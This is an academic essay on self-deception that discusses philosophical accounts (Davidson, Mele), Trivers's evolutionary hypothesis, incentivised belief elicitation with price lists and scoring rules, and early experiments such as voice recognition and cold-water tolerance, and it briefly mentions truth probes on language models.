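# Detecting self-deception by comparing what people and AI systems say with how they bet and act

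## Lying, self-deception and what it means to believe something

Self-deception is coming to hold or profess a false belief, against the evidence one has, because one wants it to be true or gains from it. Philosophers, psychologists, biologists and economists have all written about it, but they agree on little beyond that description. Even the definition and the standard examples are in dispute, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006). One practical difficulty is that a self-deceived person and a liar can say the same thing, and both will say they mean it if asked. Researchers have therefore looked at what people do when money or a real choice depends on the truth, and more recently they have tried similar tests on language models, the AI systems that produce text.

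Such a test has to sort out cases like this invented one. Dana takes part in an experiment on sharing. The experimenter gives her twenty dollars to divide as she likes between herself and an anonymous partner. Before deciding, she sees how people in the partner's position behaved in earlier rounds, and most of them split the money evenly. Dana keeps eighteen dollars. When the experimenter asks her why, she says that the partner would have been just as selfish, but in fact the partner would have split the money evenly.

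Her remark is a *stated belief*, which is what a person or model reports when asked, with no reward for being right or penalty for being wrong. Very different states of mind could produce it. Dana may be telling a *lie*, a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes so that someone else will believe it. If so, she thinks the partner would have shared, and she wants to look less greedy. Or she may be venting because the question irritated her. That would make her remark an *expressive answer*, the kind that people give in surveys to show loyalty or feeling and may not believe. Unlike someone telling a lie, she need not care whether the experimenter believes her.

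If Dana has deceived herself, there are again two possibilities. With a *dual belief*, she keeps, at some level, an accurate belief that the partner would have shared, alongside the false one she professes. With a *single distorted belief*, she has only the false one, because she never formed the accurate one. Perhaps she skimmed past the even splits, dwelt on the one player who took everything, and drew her conclusion from him.

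### Two beliefs or one

The traditional account treats self-deception as a lie that a person tells herself. An ordinary liar knows the truth and intends her victim to believe something else. If the liar and the victim are the same person, two paradoxes follow. The static paradox is that she must believe both that the partner would have shared and that the partner would not have. The dynamic paradox is that she must trick herself while knowing how the trick is meant to work, and such knowledge normally makes a trick fail. A few philosophers have concluded that self-deception is impossible.

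Most defenders of the traditional account instead divide the mind, some of them over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an official who destroys the records of her own wrongdoing and forges a diary, expecting to forget that she did so. A year later the diary convinces her that she is innocent, so she never holds both beliefs at once. But few cases look like this. A scholar can deceive herself about the quality of her article while she is reading the letter that rejects it, which leaves no time for forgetting.

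Others divide the mind at a single moment. The philosopher Donald Davidson assumed less than most of them, positing only a boundary that keeps conflicting attitudes apart, not a second agent inside the head. This is less strange than it sounds, because a person can believe a claim and also believe its negation without ever combining them into a belief in a contradiction.

Davidson argued that self-deceivers must hold the accurate belief because it gives them a motive for the bias. Dana has no reason to look away from the even splits unless she sees that they count against her, so that awareness is part of what explains her biased handling of the evidence. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez added that self-deception is selective, since people want many things to be true but deceive themselves about only some of them. An intention to deceive oneself would explain why one belief became distorted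 and another did not, whereas a wish is present in both cases and so cannot explain the difference by itself.

Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, rejected the comparison with lying from which all this starts. In one ordinary sense, to deceive someone is simply to cause a false belief, and people do that by accident all the time. Mele told his son that some keys were on a desk when they were not; he deceived the boy without intending to and without knowing the truth himself. Self-deception, on this account, is a false belief that a person's own motives have produced by biasing how she treats evidence. Mele gave four conditions that are jointly enough for it:

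1. The belief that the person acquires is false.
2. She treats evidence that bears on it, or seems to, in a way that her motives bias.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief, and does so in the normal way rather than through some freak chain of events.
4. The evidence she has at the time supports the opposite belief better.

None of this requires Dana to have known the truth or planned anything. She may misread unwelcome evidence, focus on welcome evidence, or search harder for evidence on one side than the other. Mele did not think the fourth condition was strictly necessary, because someone who searches selectively enough can end up with a collection of evidence that really favours the falsehood.

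Mele's best empirical support came from an experiment the psychologist Ziva Kunda published in 1987. She had 75 women and 86 men read an article alleging that caffeine caused a breast disease linked in its advanced stages to cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Among the men, whom the article did not threaten, the difference was much smaller and in the opposite direction. When the reported danger was modest, the difference among the women disappeared. Mele explains that the threatened women either read more critically or read less carefully. In either case, they don't first believe the claim and then talk themselves out of it.

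This is good evidence that motives affect what people report. It is weaker evidence about what they believe, since the women rated how convinced they were on a six-point scale and nothing depended on their answers. A heavy coffee drinker who was privately alarmed by the article could have given the same rating as one who was unconvinced. It would help to know whether the heavy coffee drinkers kept drinking coffee afterwards.

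Mele's answer to Davidson does not depend on that experiment. Many biases operate without a motive: people remember vivid facts better than dull ones, and they look for confirming instances of whatever hypothesis they are testing. A desire can trigger these ordinary processes, for instance by making welcome facts more vivid, and the person need not notice that her evidence points the other way. Mele explained selectivity by the consequences of being wrong. The encyclopedia's example is Josh, who would hate to learn that exploited farmers produce his favourite chocolate, and who therefore demands a lot of evidence before he will believe it. If he worked for a fair-trade organisation, where he would lose his credibility by being wrong, he would be more sensitive to the same evidence, although he would still want the same thing to be true. Bermúdez replied that even when the consequences of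 error favour self-deception, it need not follow. That seems right, though an intentional account has a similar gap, since it does not explain why people form such intentions in some cases and not in others.

Mele's account also seems to leave out some cases. Perring (1997) objected that people sometimes ignore upsetting evidence on purpose, knowing that they are putting their peace of mind ahead of the truth. This may not be self-deception. The philosopher Richard Holton has argued that someone who would readily admit to ignoring the evidence is wilfully ignorant and is not mistaken about herself. Partly to meet worries of this kind, Mele later added two conditions to his list: the person consciously thinks there is a significant chance that her belief is false, and she wrongly believes that her reasoning is properly directed.

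Mele has the better argument about what self-deception requires. Motivated bias is enough to produce a false belief that the person would not otherwise hold, and it raises neither paradox. This does not show that dual beliefs never occur, and Mele did not say that it did. Some of the remaining disagreement is about which cases should be called self-deception. Critics describe people with a single distorted belief as deluded rather than self-deceived, while some of Mele's allies reply that a person who still knows the truth is hardly deceived at all. The definition used here includes both conditions, so we need evidence to tell which one a given person is in.

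### Belief as readiness to act

On one view, to believe something is to have a set of dispositions, and the disposition to assert it is one among many. What a person says is therefore only part of the evidence for what he believes. Someone who believes that the ice is thin will say so if asked, but he will also stay off it, call back his dog and feel uneasy watching a skater. These dispositions usually occur together, so nobody needs to decide which of them matters most.

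A person's dispositions can conflict, as in the philosopher Amélie Rorty's example of Dr. Androvna, a cancer specialist who believes, or at least says, that she does not have cancer. Meanwhile she draws up a detailed will and writes unusually effusive letters that read like farewells. Half of her dispositions fit the belief that she is well and half fit the belief that she is dying. If a belief is just the full set of matching dispositions, there seems to be no fact about which belief she has. Eric Schwitzgebel calls this condition "in-between believing", and some philosophers think it describes self-deceivers generally.

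Others give a more definite account of what Androvna believes. She may believe that she is dying, in which case her denial is a sincere avowal or a kind of pretence that falls short of belief. Or she might be wrong about her own mind. She would then believe that she believes she is well, which would explain what she says, while a different belief explains why she writes a will. Mele's reading assumes the least. On his reading, Androvna believes that she does not have cancer but also thinks there is a significant chance that she does, and a significant chance of dying is reason enough to write a will.

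On Mele's reading, a person believes something if her confidence in it is above one half. Suppose Dana is 60 per cent sure that her partner would have been selfish. She can say so flatly and sincerely, then turn down a bet that is worth taking only if she is at least 80 per cent sure. Her words and actions differ even though she has a single, unchanged belief. A mismatch between speech and action can therefore indicate a hidden second belief only if it is larger than ordinary doubt would explain.

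In other cases, a person's words and actions reflect the same false belief. Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, describes a businesswoman who sees signs that her firm will fail, maintains that things are picking up, and takes out a loan because she believes profits are on their way. Van Leeuwen nonetheless holds that a self-deceiver is at some level aware of information that would lead her to the correct belief, so acting on the false belief does not show how much of that information she has registered. What a choice reveals about belief also depends on who would bear the loss if the belief were false. An owner who privately expected her firm to fail might also take out a loan if the bank would bear most of the loss.

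### Why self-deception might have evolved

Acting on false beliefs is harmful, so the existence of self-deception is a puzzle for biology. In the Scientific American interview *The Hidden Logic of Deception*, the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers recalled asking how selection could favour such good organs of perception and then distort the information on its way to the conscious mind. He had published his answer in 1976, in one sentence of his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. If animals deceive one another, selection will favour those that can spot deception, and this ought to "select for a degree of self-deception", because an animal that is unaware of its own motives does not give them away.

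von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, worked the idea out for human beings. A conscious liar may show signs of nerves or of knowing too much, and has the mental labour of keeping the truth and the story apart. A person who believes the story shows no such signs and carries no such load. If the falsehood comes to light, she may also face milder punishment, since she can honestly say that she was mistaken. And people who overrate themselves display more confidence than they have earned, which brings social advantages of its own. If Dana really thinks that her partner would have been selfish, she can look the experimenter in the eye.

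Von Hippel and Trivers proposed that one person can be both deceiver and deceived because mental processes can run separately, so that conscious memories or attitudes differ from unconscious ones, and automatic processes from controlled ones. The journal printed their article with commentaries, several of which bear on what a test of self-deception could find.

The psychologist Steven Pinker admired the 1976 sentence but thought that others had applied it too broadly. Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, argued that the term "self-deception" applies only where a mind holds two representations of the same fact, one accurate and one inaccurate, and the part with the accurate one controls what the other part receives. By this definition, a thermostat that reads too high is not deceiving itself, and neither is a person who overrates her looks,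 unless there is some sign that her brain has also registered them correctly.

Pinker also argued against the popular idea that people are overoptimistic because optimism motivates them. Suppose a venture has a 35 per cent chance of success and is worth trying. Evolution could have produced a creature that acts only when it thinks its chances exceed 50 per cent but mistakes the 35 for 70, or one that sees the 35 correctly and acts on anything above 30. The second design is better, because other decisions draw on the same information. Someone who habitually dresses too warmly could doctor her thermometer to read five degrees high, but when it shows 35 degrees Fahrenheit on a 30-degree night, she will leave her potted plants outside and they will die, so she would do better to change the temperature at which she puts on a sweater. Pinker accepted that the argument fails when there is an audience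 to fool, since an audience can react to the belief itself and not only to the behaviour it produces.

In their reply to the commentaries, the two authors did not accept that self-deception requires two representations. On their account, someone who stops looking as soon as the evidence turns pleasant has deceived himself, even if he never learned the unwelcome fact. This puts them closer to Mele than the phrase "deceiver and deceived" suggests. Their hypothesis therefore does not predict a hidden accurate belief in every case, and a failure to find one would not refute it.

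Egan (2011) argued in *Self-deception is adaptive in itself* that if self-deception benefits the person directly, it may have evolved for those benefits, even with no one else to fool. The other side replies, according to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, that feeling good does nothing on its own for survival or reproduction, and that if more motivation were useful, people could have evolved to be more motivated without distorting reality. This reply is close to Pinker's. The same article cites 2012 work by the psychologist Cameron Anderson, who found that others see overconfident people as more competent and grant them higher status. That fits the hypothesis but does not test its central claim, that a person who believes her own exaggeration persuades better than one who knowingly exaggerates.

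Another commentary, *Understanding self-deception demands a co-evolutionary framework* (2011), uses the arms-race argument against the theory, arguing that selection should also have favoured audiences that resist claims inflated by self-deception. In his original sentence, Trivers already assumed that listeners get better at detecting lies, so it is hard to see why they would not also get better at resisting these claims. A listener who has learned that sincere people are often wrong in their own favour will put less weight on sincerity, and might look instead at what the speaker is prepared to stake on the claim.

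McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, in *Protesting too much*, criticised the theory for ignoring the moral cost that deceivers feel and the question of whether self-deceptive speech is credible. Their alternative is self-signalling, in which people say or do something partly for what it will tell them about themselves. On this reading, Dana is the audience for her own remark. That would explain why some self-deceivers repeat their affirmations ritually, and why what they say often differs from what they believe. A bet also has the best chance of catching her on this reading, because she does not fully believe her own message.

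### Two kinds of test

A *mismatch detector* is any instrument meant to detect a conflict between a statement and the speaker's inner state. One example is the polygraph, which records bodily reactions that are supposed to accompany lying. Another is a truth probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal activations to predict whether the model treats a statement as true. These instruments can work only if something in the speaker conflicts with the statement.

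A *revealed-belief test* compares the stated belief with a *revealed belief*, the belief inferred from a bet or choice whose payoff depends on the truth. The experimenter could offer Dana ten dollars for correctly predicting how her partner will divide the same twenty dollars, then compare her prediction with her remark and with what her partner does.

When people state beliefs that flatter or excuse them, do they still hold those beliefs once money or a real choice depends on the truth? Can tests based on bets and actions detect distortions in what a speaker sincerely believes, which a detector that looks for a mismatch between her words and her beliefs would miss?

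## How a bet reveals a belief, and which kinds of self-deception it can expose

Suppose the experimenter asks Dana how likely her partner is to split the money evenly, and she says 20 per cent. A number is more useful than her original remark, which she could have meant sincerely and still refused to bet on because of ordinary doubt. The experimenter can compare the probability she states directly with the one inferred from her bets.

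### Price lists and scoring rules

A *price list* is a series of choices between a bet on an event and a lottery with known odds. Each row of Dana's list offers her a bet that pays ten dollars if the partner splits evenly, or a lottery that pays the same amount. The lottery's chance of winning is 1 per cent on row 1, 2 per cent on row 2, and so on up to 100. Dana should take the bet as long as she thinks it is more likely to pay than the lottery, then switch to the lottery. Afterwards the experimenter picks one row at random and pays her according to her choice on that row.

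Dana takes the bet on rows 1 to 44 and the lottery from row 45 onwards, so her revealed belief is about 45 per cent. If she really believed 20 per cent, many of her choices would make no sense. On row 40, for instance, she turned down a 40 per cent chance of ten dollars for what she had just called a 20 per cent chance. She could have matched her words by taking the lottery from row 21. But if she believes 45 per cent, giving up the better option on rows 21 to 44 would have lowered her overall chance of winning by 3 percentage points, which is worth 30 cents.

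The economist Healy notes in *ExpEcon Methods* that this method only requires people to prefer the better option on each row, not to multiply any probabilities. In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, Healy also advises experimenters to ask about one randomly chosen person rather than about the share of people who cooperate, because a belief about one person is a single probability, while a belief about a share is a distribution.

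The main alternative is a *proper scoring rule*, a payment formula that gives people the highest expected reward when they report their real probability. In one widely used version, Dana reports a probability r and wins a fixed prize with probability 1 − (R − r)², where R is 1 if the partner splits evenly and 0 if not. *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009) showed how to carry this out. The experimenter draws a random number and pays the prize if Dana's error, here (R − r)², is smaller than that number.

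Suppose that Dana believes the probability is p. By her own lights, R will be 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so her chance of winning is

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²] = 1 − p + 2pr − r² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The term p(1 − p) reflects Dana's uncertainty, and her report can't change it. The last term is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, so she does best to report what she believes. Any other report lowers her chance of winning by (r − p)².

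The penalty is the square of the gap between the report and the belief, so a modest distortion barely lowers the chance of winning. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, give the example of a person who believes an event is 80 per cent likely. She wins 84 per cent of the time if she reports 80 per cent, 83 per cent of the time if she reports 70, and 80 per cent of the time if she reports 60. Healy shows that the price list is equivalent to a scoring rule with half this penalty, (r − p)²/2, where r is the report and p is the belief.

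Dana believes 45 per cent, so reporting 35 would cost her ten cents of a ten-dollar prize under the quadratic rule and five cents under the price list. Even reporting 20 under the quadratic rule would cost her only about 63 cents. If continuing to say that her partner is selfish is worth a dollar to her, she will say so and accept the loss. People who are paid for accuracy may therefore still give flattering answers they don't believe, particularly if the prize is small.

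### When it pays to believe one's own story

A simple model can compare the losses from lying with those from self-deception. Suppose Dana gains B if other people accept her story about the selfish partner. If she is lying, they catch her with probability d and she then loses L, so her expected loss from lying is dL. If she holds only the distorted belief, there is no lie to catch, but she acts on her error and loses c. Self-deception is therefore better for her than lying when dL > c. If dL and c both exceed B, she would do better to admit that she was greedy.

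Suppose people catch three in ten liars, and Dana would lose twenty dollars' worth of goodwill if she were caught. Lying then costs her six dollars on average. She is better off believing the story if that costs her two dollars, because she now distrusts a few people who would have treated her well, but better off lying if believing it costs her nine. In Pinker's example of the doctored thermometer, the cost of believing, c, is large because the owner's plants die in the frost. For many flattering beliefs, c is probably tiny because people seldom make decisions that depend on them.

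Game theorists have studied the lying half of this comparison. In the simplest signalling games, one player has private information and sends a message about it to another. Lying does not itself lower the sender's payoff, and it can't be detected. Navin Kartik added a reduction in the sender's payoff for sending a false message. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) adds a detector that gives off evidence of deception with some probability, which corresponds to d. The senders in these games always know the truth, whereas von Hippel and Trivers's argument depends on senders also being able to stop knowing it.

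The inequality dL > c describes what natural selection would favour, or a habit that happened to work, rather than a calculation people make when they adopt a belief. Better lie detectors raise d but leave c unchanged, so they make lying riskier without making sincere error any worse. As detection improved, a growing share of the remaining falsehoods would come from people who believed them.

With a dual belief, Dana can tell the story with conviction while her accurate belief guides her decisions, so she avoids c. The *Encyclopedia of Evolutionary Psychological Science* attributes a similar idea to Trivers, that true information tends to sit in the unconscious and false information in the conscious mind. But someone could still discover the accurate belief. If someone detects the mismatch with probability m and she loses L when that happens, her expected loss from a dual belief is mL, so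 it is her best option only if m is small enough. The model does not establish how small m is, or whether a mind can keep two beliefs apart without other disadvantages.

If a person has a single distorted belief, it will probably govern both what she says and how she bets, so there will be no mismatch to find. If Dana really believes the figure is 20 per cent, she will say 20 and switch at row 20. The experimenter then learns no more from comparing her words with her bets than he would from a lie detector. To catch the distortion, he needs to know something about the partner or about other people in Dana's position.

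### Three comparisons

Experiments on self-deception use bets in three ways. The simplest is to compare a person's report with her own bet, as with Dana's 20 and 45. A large gap suggests that she did not fully believe what she said.

An experimenter can also compare bets with outcomes. One outcome proves very little, because an event with a 20 per cent chance will sometimes happen. Over many people or many questions, though, events that bettors think are 20 per cent likely should happen about a fifth of the time if the bettors are right. If the partners of people like Dana split evenly in 60 per cent of cases, bets that imply 20 per cent are badly wrong. These people may still be honestly mistaken, perhaps because the evidence was confusing or because they are bad at judging strangers.

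To tell honest error from motivated error, an experimenter can compare people who have a motive to believe something with people who don't, ideally assigning the motive at random. In *Conveniently Upset*, Di Tella and Perez-Truglia (2010) varied how much players in a sharing game could take from their partners. Players who could take more did, which gave them more to excuse. If they also report a lower opinion of their partners, although the partners are no different, the temptation has probably changed either what they believe or what they are willing to report. Paying players for accurate answers helps to distinguish between these two explanations.

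The table lists the results expected from each comparison and from a mismatch detector that works as intended, assuming that bets measure beliefs well and that a person whose belief is undistorted has read the evidence correctly.

| | Report against bet | Bet against outcome | People with a motive against people without | Mismatch detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | Gap | Bets accurate | Reports differ, bets do not | Mismatch |
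| Expressive answer | Gap | Bets accurate | Reports differ, bets do not | Mismatch, but perhaps a faint one, since the speaker may not be trying to deceive |
| Dual belief | Gap, if the accurate belief guides the bet | Bets accurate, on the same condition | Reports differ; bets do not, on the same condition | Mismatch, if the instrument reaches the accurate belief |
| Single distorted belief | No gap | Bets wrong in the flattering direction | Reports and bets both differ | No mismatch |

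The case in the bottom row is the strongest reason to use bets. A mismatch detector misses a single distorted belief by design, and comparing reports with bets misses it too. The other two comparisons can catch it, but only across a group. If people with a motive bet at 25 per cent on average and people without one bet at 45, the motive has distorted beliefs in the first group, but this does not show which members deceived themselves.

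A gap between what someone reports and how they bet is easier to see in a single person but harder to interpret. Andreoni and Sanchez, in *Fooling Myself or Fooling Observers?*, reason that if people's stated beliefs differ from their revealed beliefs, and the revealed beliefs are close to the truth, then people are mainly protecting their image in the eyes of others by promoting beliefs they know to be incorrect. That would be lying, but someone who held a dual belief or was venting could show the same pattern.

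Varying the audience would help distinguish lying from self-deception. *Belief elicitation when more than money matters* (Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli, 2022) describes an experiment by Ewers and Zimmermann in which some participants privately typed a judgement of their own quiz performance into a computer, while others also announced it to the group. The public judgements were significantly more flattering. If Dana says 20 per cent to the experimenter but 45 per cent on an anonymous form, she is probably lying. If she says 20 both times but bets at 45, it is more plausible that she has fooled some part of herself, though she may just be used to telling the story.

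The mismatch detector would do better than bets if someone with an unconscious accurate belief filled in a price list using her conscious, false one. This might happen because filling in a price list is a slow, deliberate task. Her bets would look exactly like those of someone with a single distorted belief, but an instrument that could detect the hidden belief would tell the two people apart.

### Beliefs that depend on the cost of error

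So far c has been fixed, but economists who study motivated belief, meaning belief that people hold partly because they like or need it, assume that the size of the distortion depends on how much harm it does. In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker assume that people enjoy looking forward to good outcomes, so optimism makes them happier now. It also makes them decide badly, because they act on the same beliefs that they enjoy. Someone who enjoys believing she will be rich tomorrow also saves as though she will be. In the model, people hold whichever beliefs give them the highest average well-being over time, counting both the anticipation and what happens in the end.

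The best beliefs in this sense are usually too optimistic. Starting from an accurate belief, a small bias brings a gain in proportion to its size, while its cost grows with the square of its size, for the same reason that the scoring-rule penalty does. A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose that each percentage point by which Dana underestimates her partner is worth one cent to her in comfort, and that the only decision affected is the ten-dollar price list. A bias of b points then costs her b²/20 cents:

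- At 1 point, she gains one cent and loses a twentieth of a cent.
- At 10 points, she gains ten cents and loses five, which is the best she can do.
- At 20 points, the gain and the loss are both twenty cents.

If the prize were a hundred dollars, the best bias would be 1 point. Raising the stakes shrinks the distortion without removing it.

In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, people bet on their distorted beliefs, sometimes against one another. In one example, identical investors trade a risky asset that has a 75 per cent chance of a good outcome. In equilibrium, 78 per cent of them put that chance at 82 per cent and buy the asset, and the rest put it at 38 per cent and bet against it. All of them are wrong, but each would sincerely state the belief he bets on, so only a comparison with the true probability would reveal the error.

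In *Mindful Economics*, Bénabou and Tirole (2016) model how a person could arrive at such a belief. She receives good or bad news, later decides how to act, and finally learns the truth. Before deciding, she can fail to take in bad news, or remember it as ambiguous or even good, because the belief is pleasant or keeps her motivated. This harms her when it leads to a worse decision. Bénabou and Tirole expect more distortion where being wrong does the individual little harm. The usual example is politics, since one voter's mistaken opinion hardly ever changes an election.

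Bénabou and Tirole also identify a kind of stake that can increase self-deception. Someone who owns a house she cannot easily sell gains if prices rise, whether or not she forecast the rise. The more she has invested in the house, the more she wants to believe that prices will go up. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment in which Guy Mayraz randomly made participants "farmers" or "bakers" and had them forecast the price at which they would later trade. Their forecasts leaned towards the price that would benefit them, and varied with how much money they stood to gain from it. Money therefore does not always make people more realistic. A prize for accuracy should reduce distortion, while a stake in one particular answer should increase it, and many real decisions involve both.

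These models raise a serious objection to betting tests, because if beliefs respond to the stakes, offering a bet may change the belief it is meant to measure. Brunnermeier and Parker suggest that people start with an optimistic view and think harder about it as the stakes rise. If so, Dana may have sincerely believed 20 per cent when she spoke, then thought harder when she saw the price list and revised her estimate to 45. She would have held only one belief at a time, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that she had known better all along.

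Raising the prize does not settle whether Dana is lying or holds a motivated belief. If she believed 45 per cent throughout but got a cent's worth of comfort from each point of exaggeration, her calculation would be the same as in the example above. She would exaggerate by 10 points for a ten-dollar prize and by 1 point for a hundred-dollar prize. Lying and motivated belief both shrink as the stakes rise, and in this simple case they shrink at the same rate.

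The size of the prize is still informative, however. If Dana abandons a 25-point distortion to save about thirty cents, either the distorted belief mattered very little to her or she never really held it. The timing of the offer also matters. Learning about the prize before she sees how earlier partners behaved may make her read the evidence more carefully. If she learns about it afterwards and cannot look at the evidence again, she has to bet using what she already took in, so an accurate bet shows that she had at least registered the unwelcome facts. She might still not have drawn the conclusion from them until she was offered the prize.

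The experimenter could also ask her again, without payment, right after the bet. If thinking about the bet changed her mind, she should now say something close to 45. If she goes back to 20, her statements and her bets are probably based on different things. I would not put much weight on this check alone, because a motivated belief might return once no money was at stake, and a liar might say 45 to look consistent.

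### What else moves a bet

A bet can also misrepresent a belief that hasn't changed. One reason is the bettor's attitude to risk. The quadratic rule originally paid in dollars, and a cautious person could make her payment depend less on the outcome by reporting something closer to 50 per cent than she believed. Leonard Savage suggested keeping the payments small, so that caution hardly matters, or offering chances of winning a fixed prize instead. Since a person either wins the prize or doesn't, anyone who prefers winning should want the higher chance, however cautious she is. Hossain and Okui's version replaced the older one in many experiments for this reason. The price list has the same advantage, since both options on each row pay the same amount.

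In practice, this solves less of the problem than it should in theory. Danz and colleagues told participants the exact probability that a computer had selected a red urn rather than a blue one, then paid them to report that probability. When participants could see how each report affected their chances of winning, they made many false reports, which tended towards 50%. When the experimenters removed this information, false reports were much less common and showed no systematic bias.

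The likely reason is hedging. A person who is 99 per cent sure of red can report 89 instead, which raises her chance of winning from 2 per cent to 21 if the urn is blue and lowers it by only about one point if the urn is red. This slightly reduces her overall chance of winning, but it can look like worthwhile protection against being wrong. The problem can change a study's conclusion. When Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, men were more overconfident than women only when participants had not seen the numbers.

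The same pull toward 50 per cent could mislead an experimenter testing Dana. If she sincerely believes 20 per cent, hedging might move her paid report to 30, and the experimenter would take the gap as a sign that she had been slandering her partner. A comparison group without a motive will not fix this if its members believe 50 per cent, because hedging would not move their reports. The experimenter would need to compare her with people who had no motive and also said 20.

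Findings like these have led some researchers to ask whether payment is worth the effort. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared several payment methods with simply asking people online, and the complex methods did not always produce better data, according to the research summary *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*. But they studied induced beliefs, which are probabilities that the experimenters supply. People have no reason to flatter themselves about those, so the result is weak evidence about cases like Dana's, where the person has a reason to bias her answer.

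People also like to be consistent. Bénabou and Tirole attribute this to self-regard. Having judged correctly from the start is a sign of ability, so people want their later choices to agree with their earlier ones. Dana, having told the experimenter 20 per cent, may switch at row 20 to avoid contradicting herself, which costs her only thirty cents. This makes lies and dual beliefs look like single distorted beliefs. An experimenter can avoid the problem by asking some people only for the report and others only for the bet, or by disguising the price list, as Andreoni and Sanchez did.

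The best-measured problem is that people like betting on themselves. If someone would take a bet on her own performance over a lottery with slightly better odds, the price list will overstate her confidence. To measure by how much, Benoît and colleagues recruited 610 participants in Amsterdam and Munich, who first tried to reproduce ten strings of numbers that flashed on a screen. Before taking a logic quiz, the participants stated their chance of scoring in the top half compared with people who had taken it earlier. Half of any group is in its top half, so unbiased answers should average about 50 per cent.

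One group of participants used the standard method, in which the alternative to betting on the quiz was a random lottery. For the other group, the alternative was a bet on whether they had got one of the number strings right, adjusted to give the same chances of winning as the lottery. Either way, this second group was betting on themselves, so wanting to do that gave them no reason to inflate their answers. The average answer was 64.21 per cent with the standard method and 54.54 per cent with the new one.

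Benoît and colleagues use a formula to interpret the difference. A participant who believes p reports p(1 + C) + N under the standard method and p + N/(1 + C) under the new one. C is the extra pleasure of winning through her own performance, as a fraction of the value of the money, and N is the benefit of saying something nice about herself. The first report is always 1 + C times the second. Participants reported 64.21 under the standard method and 54.54 under the new one, a ratio of about 1.18, so they inflated their reports by about 18 per cent to bet on themselves. The standard figure exceeded 50 by 14.21 points, and at least 9.67 of those points, or 68 per cent, reflected deliberate overstatement rather than mistaken belief. The share could be higher because the 54.54 may still include some self-flattery.

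The exact percentages depend on the formula and on the assumption that people enjoy betting on their memory for numbers as much as on their logic. The new method is also harder to understand. But the gap between the groups, nearly ten points, is large and does not depend on the formula. A researcher using only the standard method would have found that people claimed a 64 per cent chance, bet as if they believed it, and were wrong on average. In the table, that pattern indicates a single distorted belief, but here most of it came from a taste for a certain kind of bet.

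In a second experiment, Benoît and colleagues found that people like betting that they have done well and dislike betting that they have done badly. People may likewise enjoy being paid for having been right about others. If so, self-deception would be harder to detect in Dana's case. The bet on her price list pays only if her partner splits evenly and her remark turns out to be wrong. She may dislike winning that way and switch to the lottery early, for example at row 35 when she believes the chance of an even split is 45 per cent, so her bets would understate how much she knew.

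## Early psychological experiments and physiological lie detection

In the first experiments on self-deception, psychologists compared what people said with how their bodies reacted, or watched what people did when they had an excuse for doing it. They did not ask anyone to bet. Some defined self-deception as holding two contradictory beliefs at once, so they looked for that.

### Recognising one's own voice

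In *Self-deception: A concept in search of a phenomenon*, Gur and Sackeim (1979) argued that a self-deceiver must hold two contradictory beliefs at the same time, be unaware of one of them, and have a motive for being unaware of it. They looked for examples in the mistakes people make about recorded voices.

In the first experiment, described by von Hippel, Shakarchi and Lakin in *Self-Serving Bias and Self-Deception*, sixty undergraduates recorded samples of their speech. They then heard these mixed with samples from other people and said whether each voice was their own, while the experimenters measured their skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly more. Everyone's skin reacted more strongly to their own voice than to other voices. When participants misidentified a voice, their skin response still tended to match the correct answer.

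If a woman said that a voice was not hers while her skin reacted as it usually did to her own voice, Gur and Sackeim inferred that she believed both that it was hers and that it was not. In interviews afterwards, very few people could tell whether they had made mistakes, which suggested that they were unaware of the accurate belief. To test for a motive, Gur and Sackeim had another 60 undergraduates succeed or fail at a task before hearing the voices. Those who had failed were more likely to deny that their own voices were theirs, and those who had succeeded were more likely to claim someone else's.

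This second experiment shows that failure can change what people say about a voice. But both results would also follow if failure made people less willing to say "that's me" and success made them more willing, neither of which requires a second belief.

The skin response is also doubtful evidence of any belief. Mele suggests that the body may react to a voice at a lower threshold than the mind needs to form even an unconscious belief about whose voice it is. *Voice recognition and self-deception* (Gibbins and Douglas, 1985) reported almost the same results when the target voice was not the listener's own. Mele notes that the voices in that research belonged to acquaintances, so the skin might have been reacting to familiarity. People also have much less reason to deceive themselves about an acquaintance's voice than about their own.

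Sackeim later accepted that the skin response does not prove that a belief exists. But in a commentary on Mele's article, he and Gur objected that if bodily reactions never count as evidence of belief, only self-reports are left, and nobody could test for a belief that a person is unaware of. They added that researchers had used such reactions for decades to detect lies. But self-reports are not the only alternative, because choices are evidence too. An experimenter could pay the listener ten dollars for each voice she identified correctly. If she kept denying that her own voice was hers, and lost money by doing so, it would be hard to maintain that she knew whose it was in any sense that affected her decisions.

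### Cold water and a healthy heart

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, studied people who could influence what they thought was a sign of their own health. Thirty-eight undergraduates held a forearm in circulating cold water for as long as they could bear it, exercised, and then repeated the cold-water test. Before the second test, the experimenters told some that people with the healthier of two types of heart can tolerate cold water for longer after exercise. They told the others that people with the healthier type can tolerate it for less time.

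Most people's tolerance changed in the direction they thought was healthy, even though staying in the water cannot improve anyone's heart. Exercise and practice would have affected both groups in the same way, so the information itself must have changed how long people kept their arms in the water.

When the experimenters asked, 29 people denied having tried to change their times and nine admitted it, according to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023). The denials could have been lies, since rigging a medical test is embarrassing to admit. However, 60 per cent of those who denied trying thought they had the healthier heart, compared with 20 per cent of those who admitted it. A person who knows that she kept her arm in the water on purpose has no reason to be reassured by the result. Tversky said at a colloquium that denying the attempt to oneself is an essential step towards concluding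 that one is in better health, the Stanford University News Service reported.

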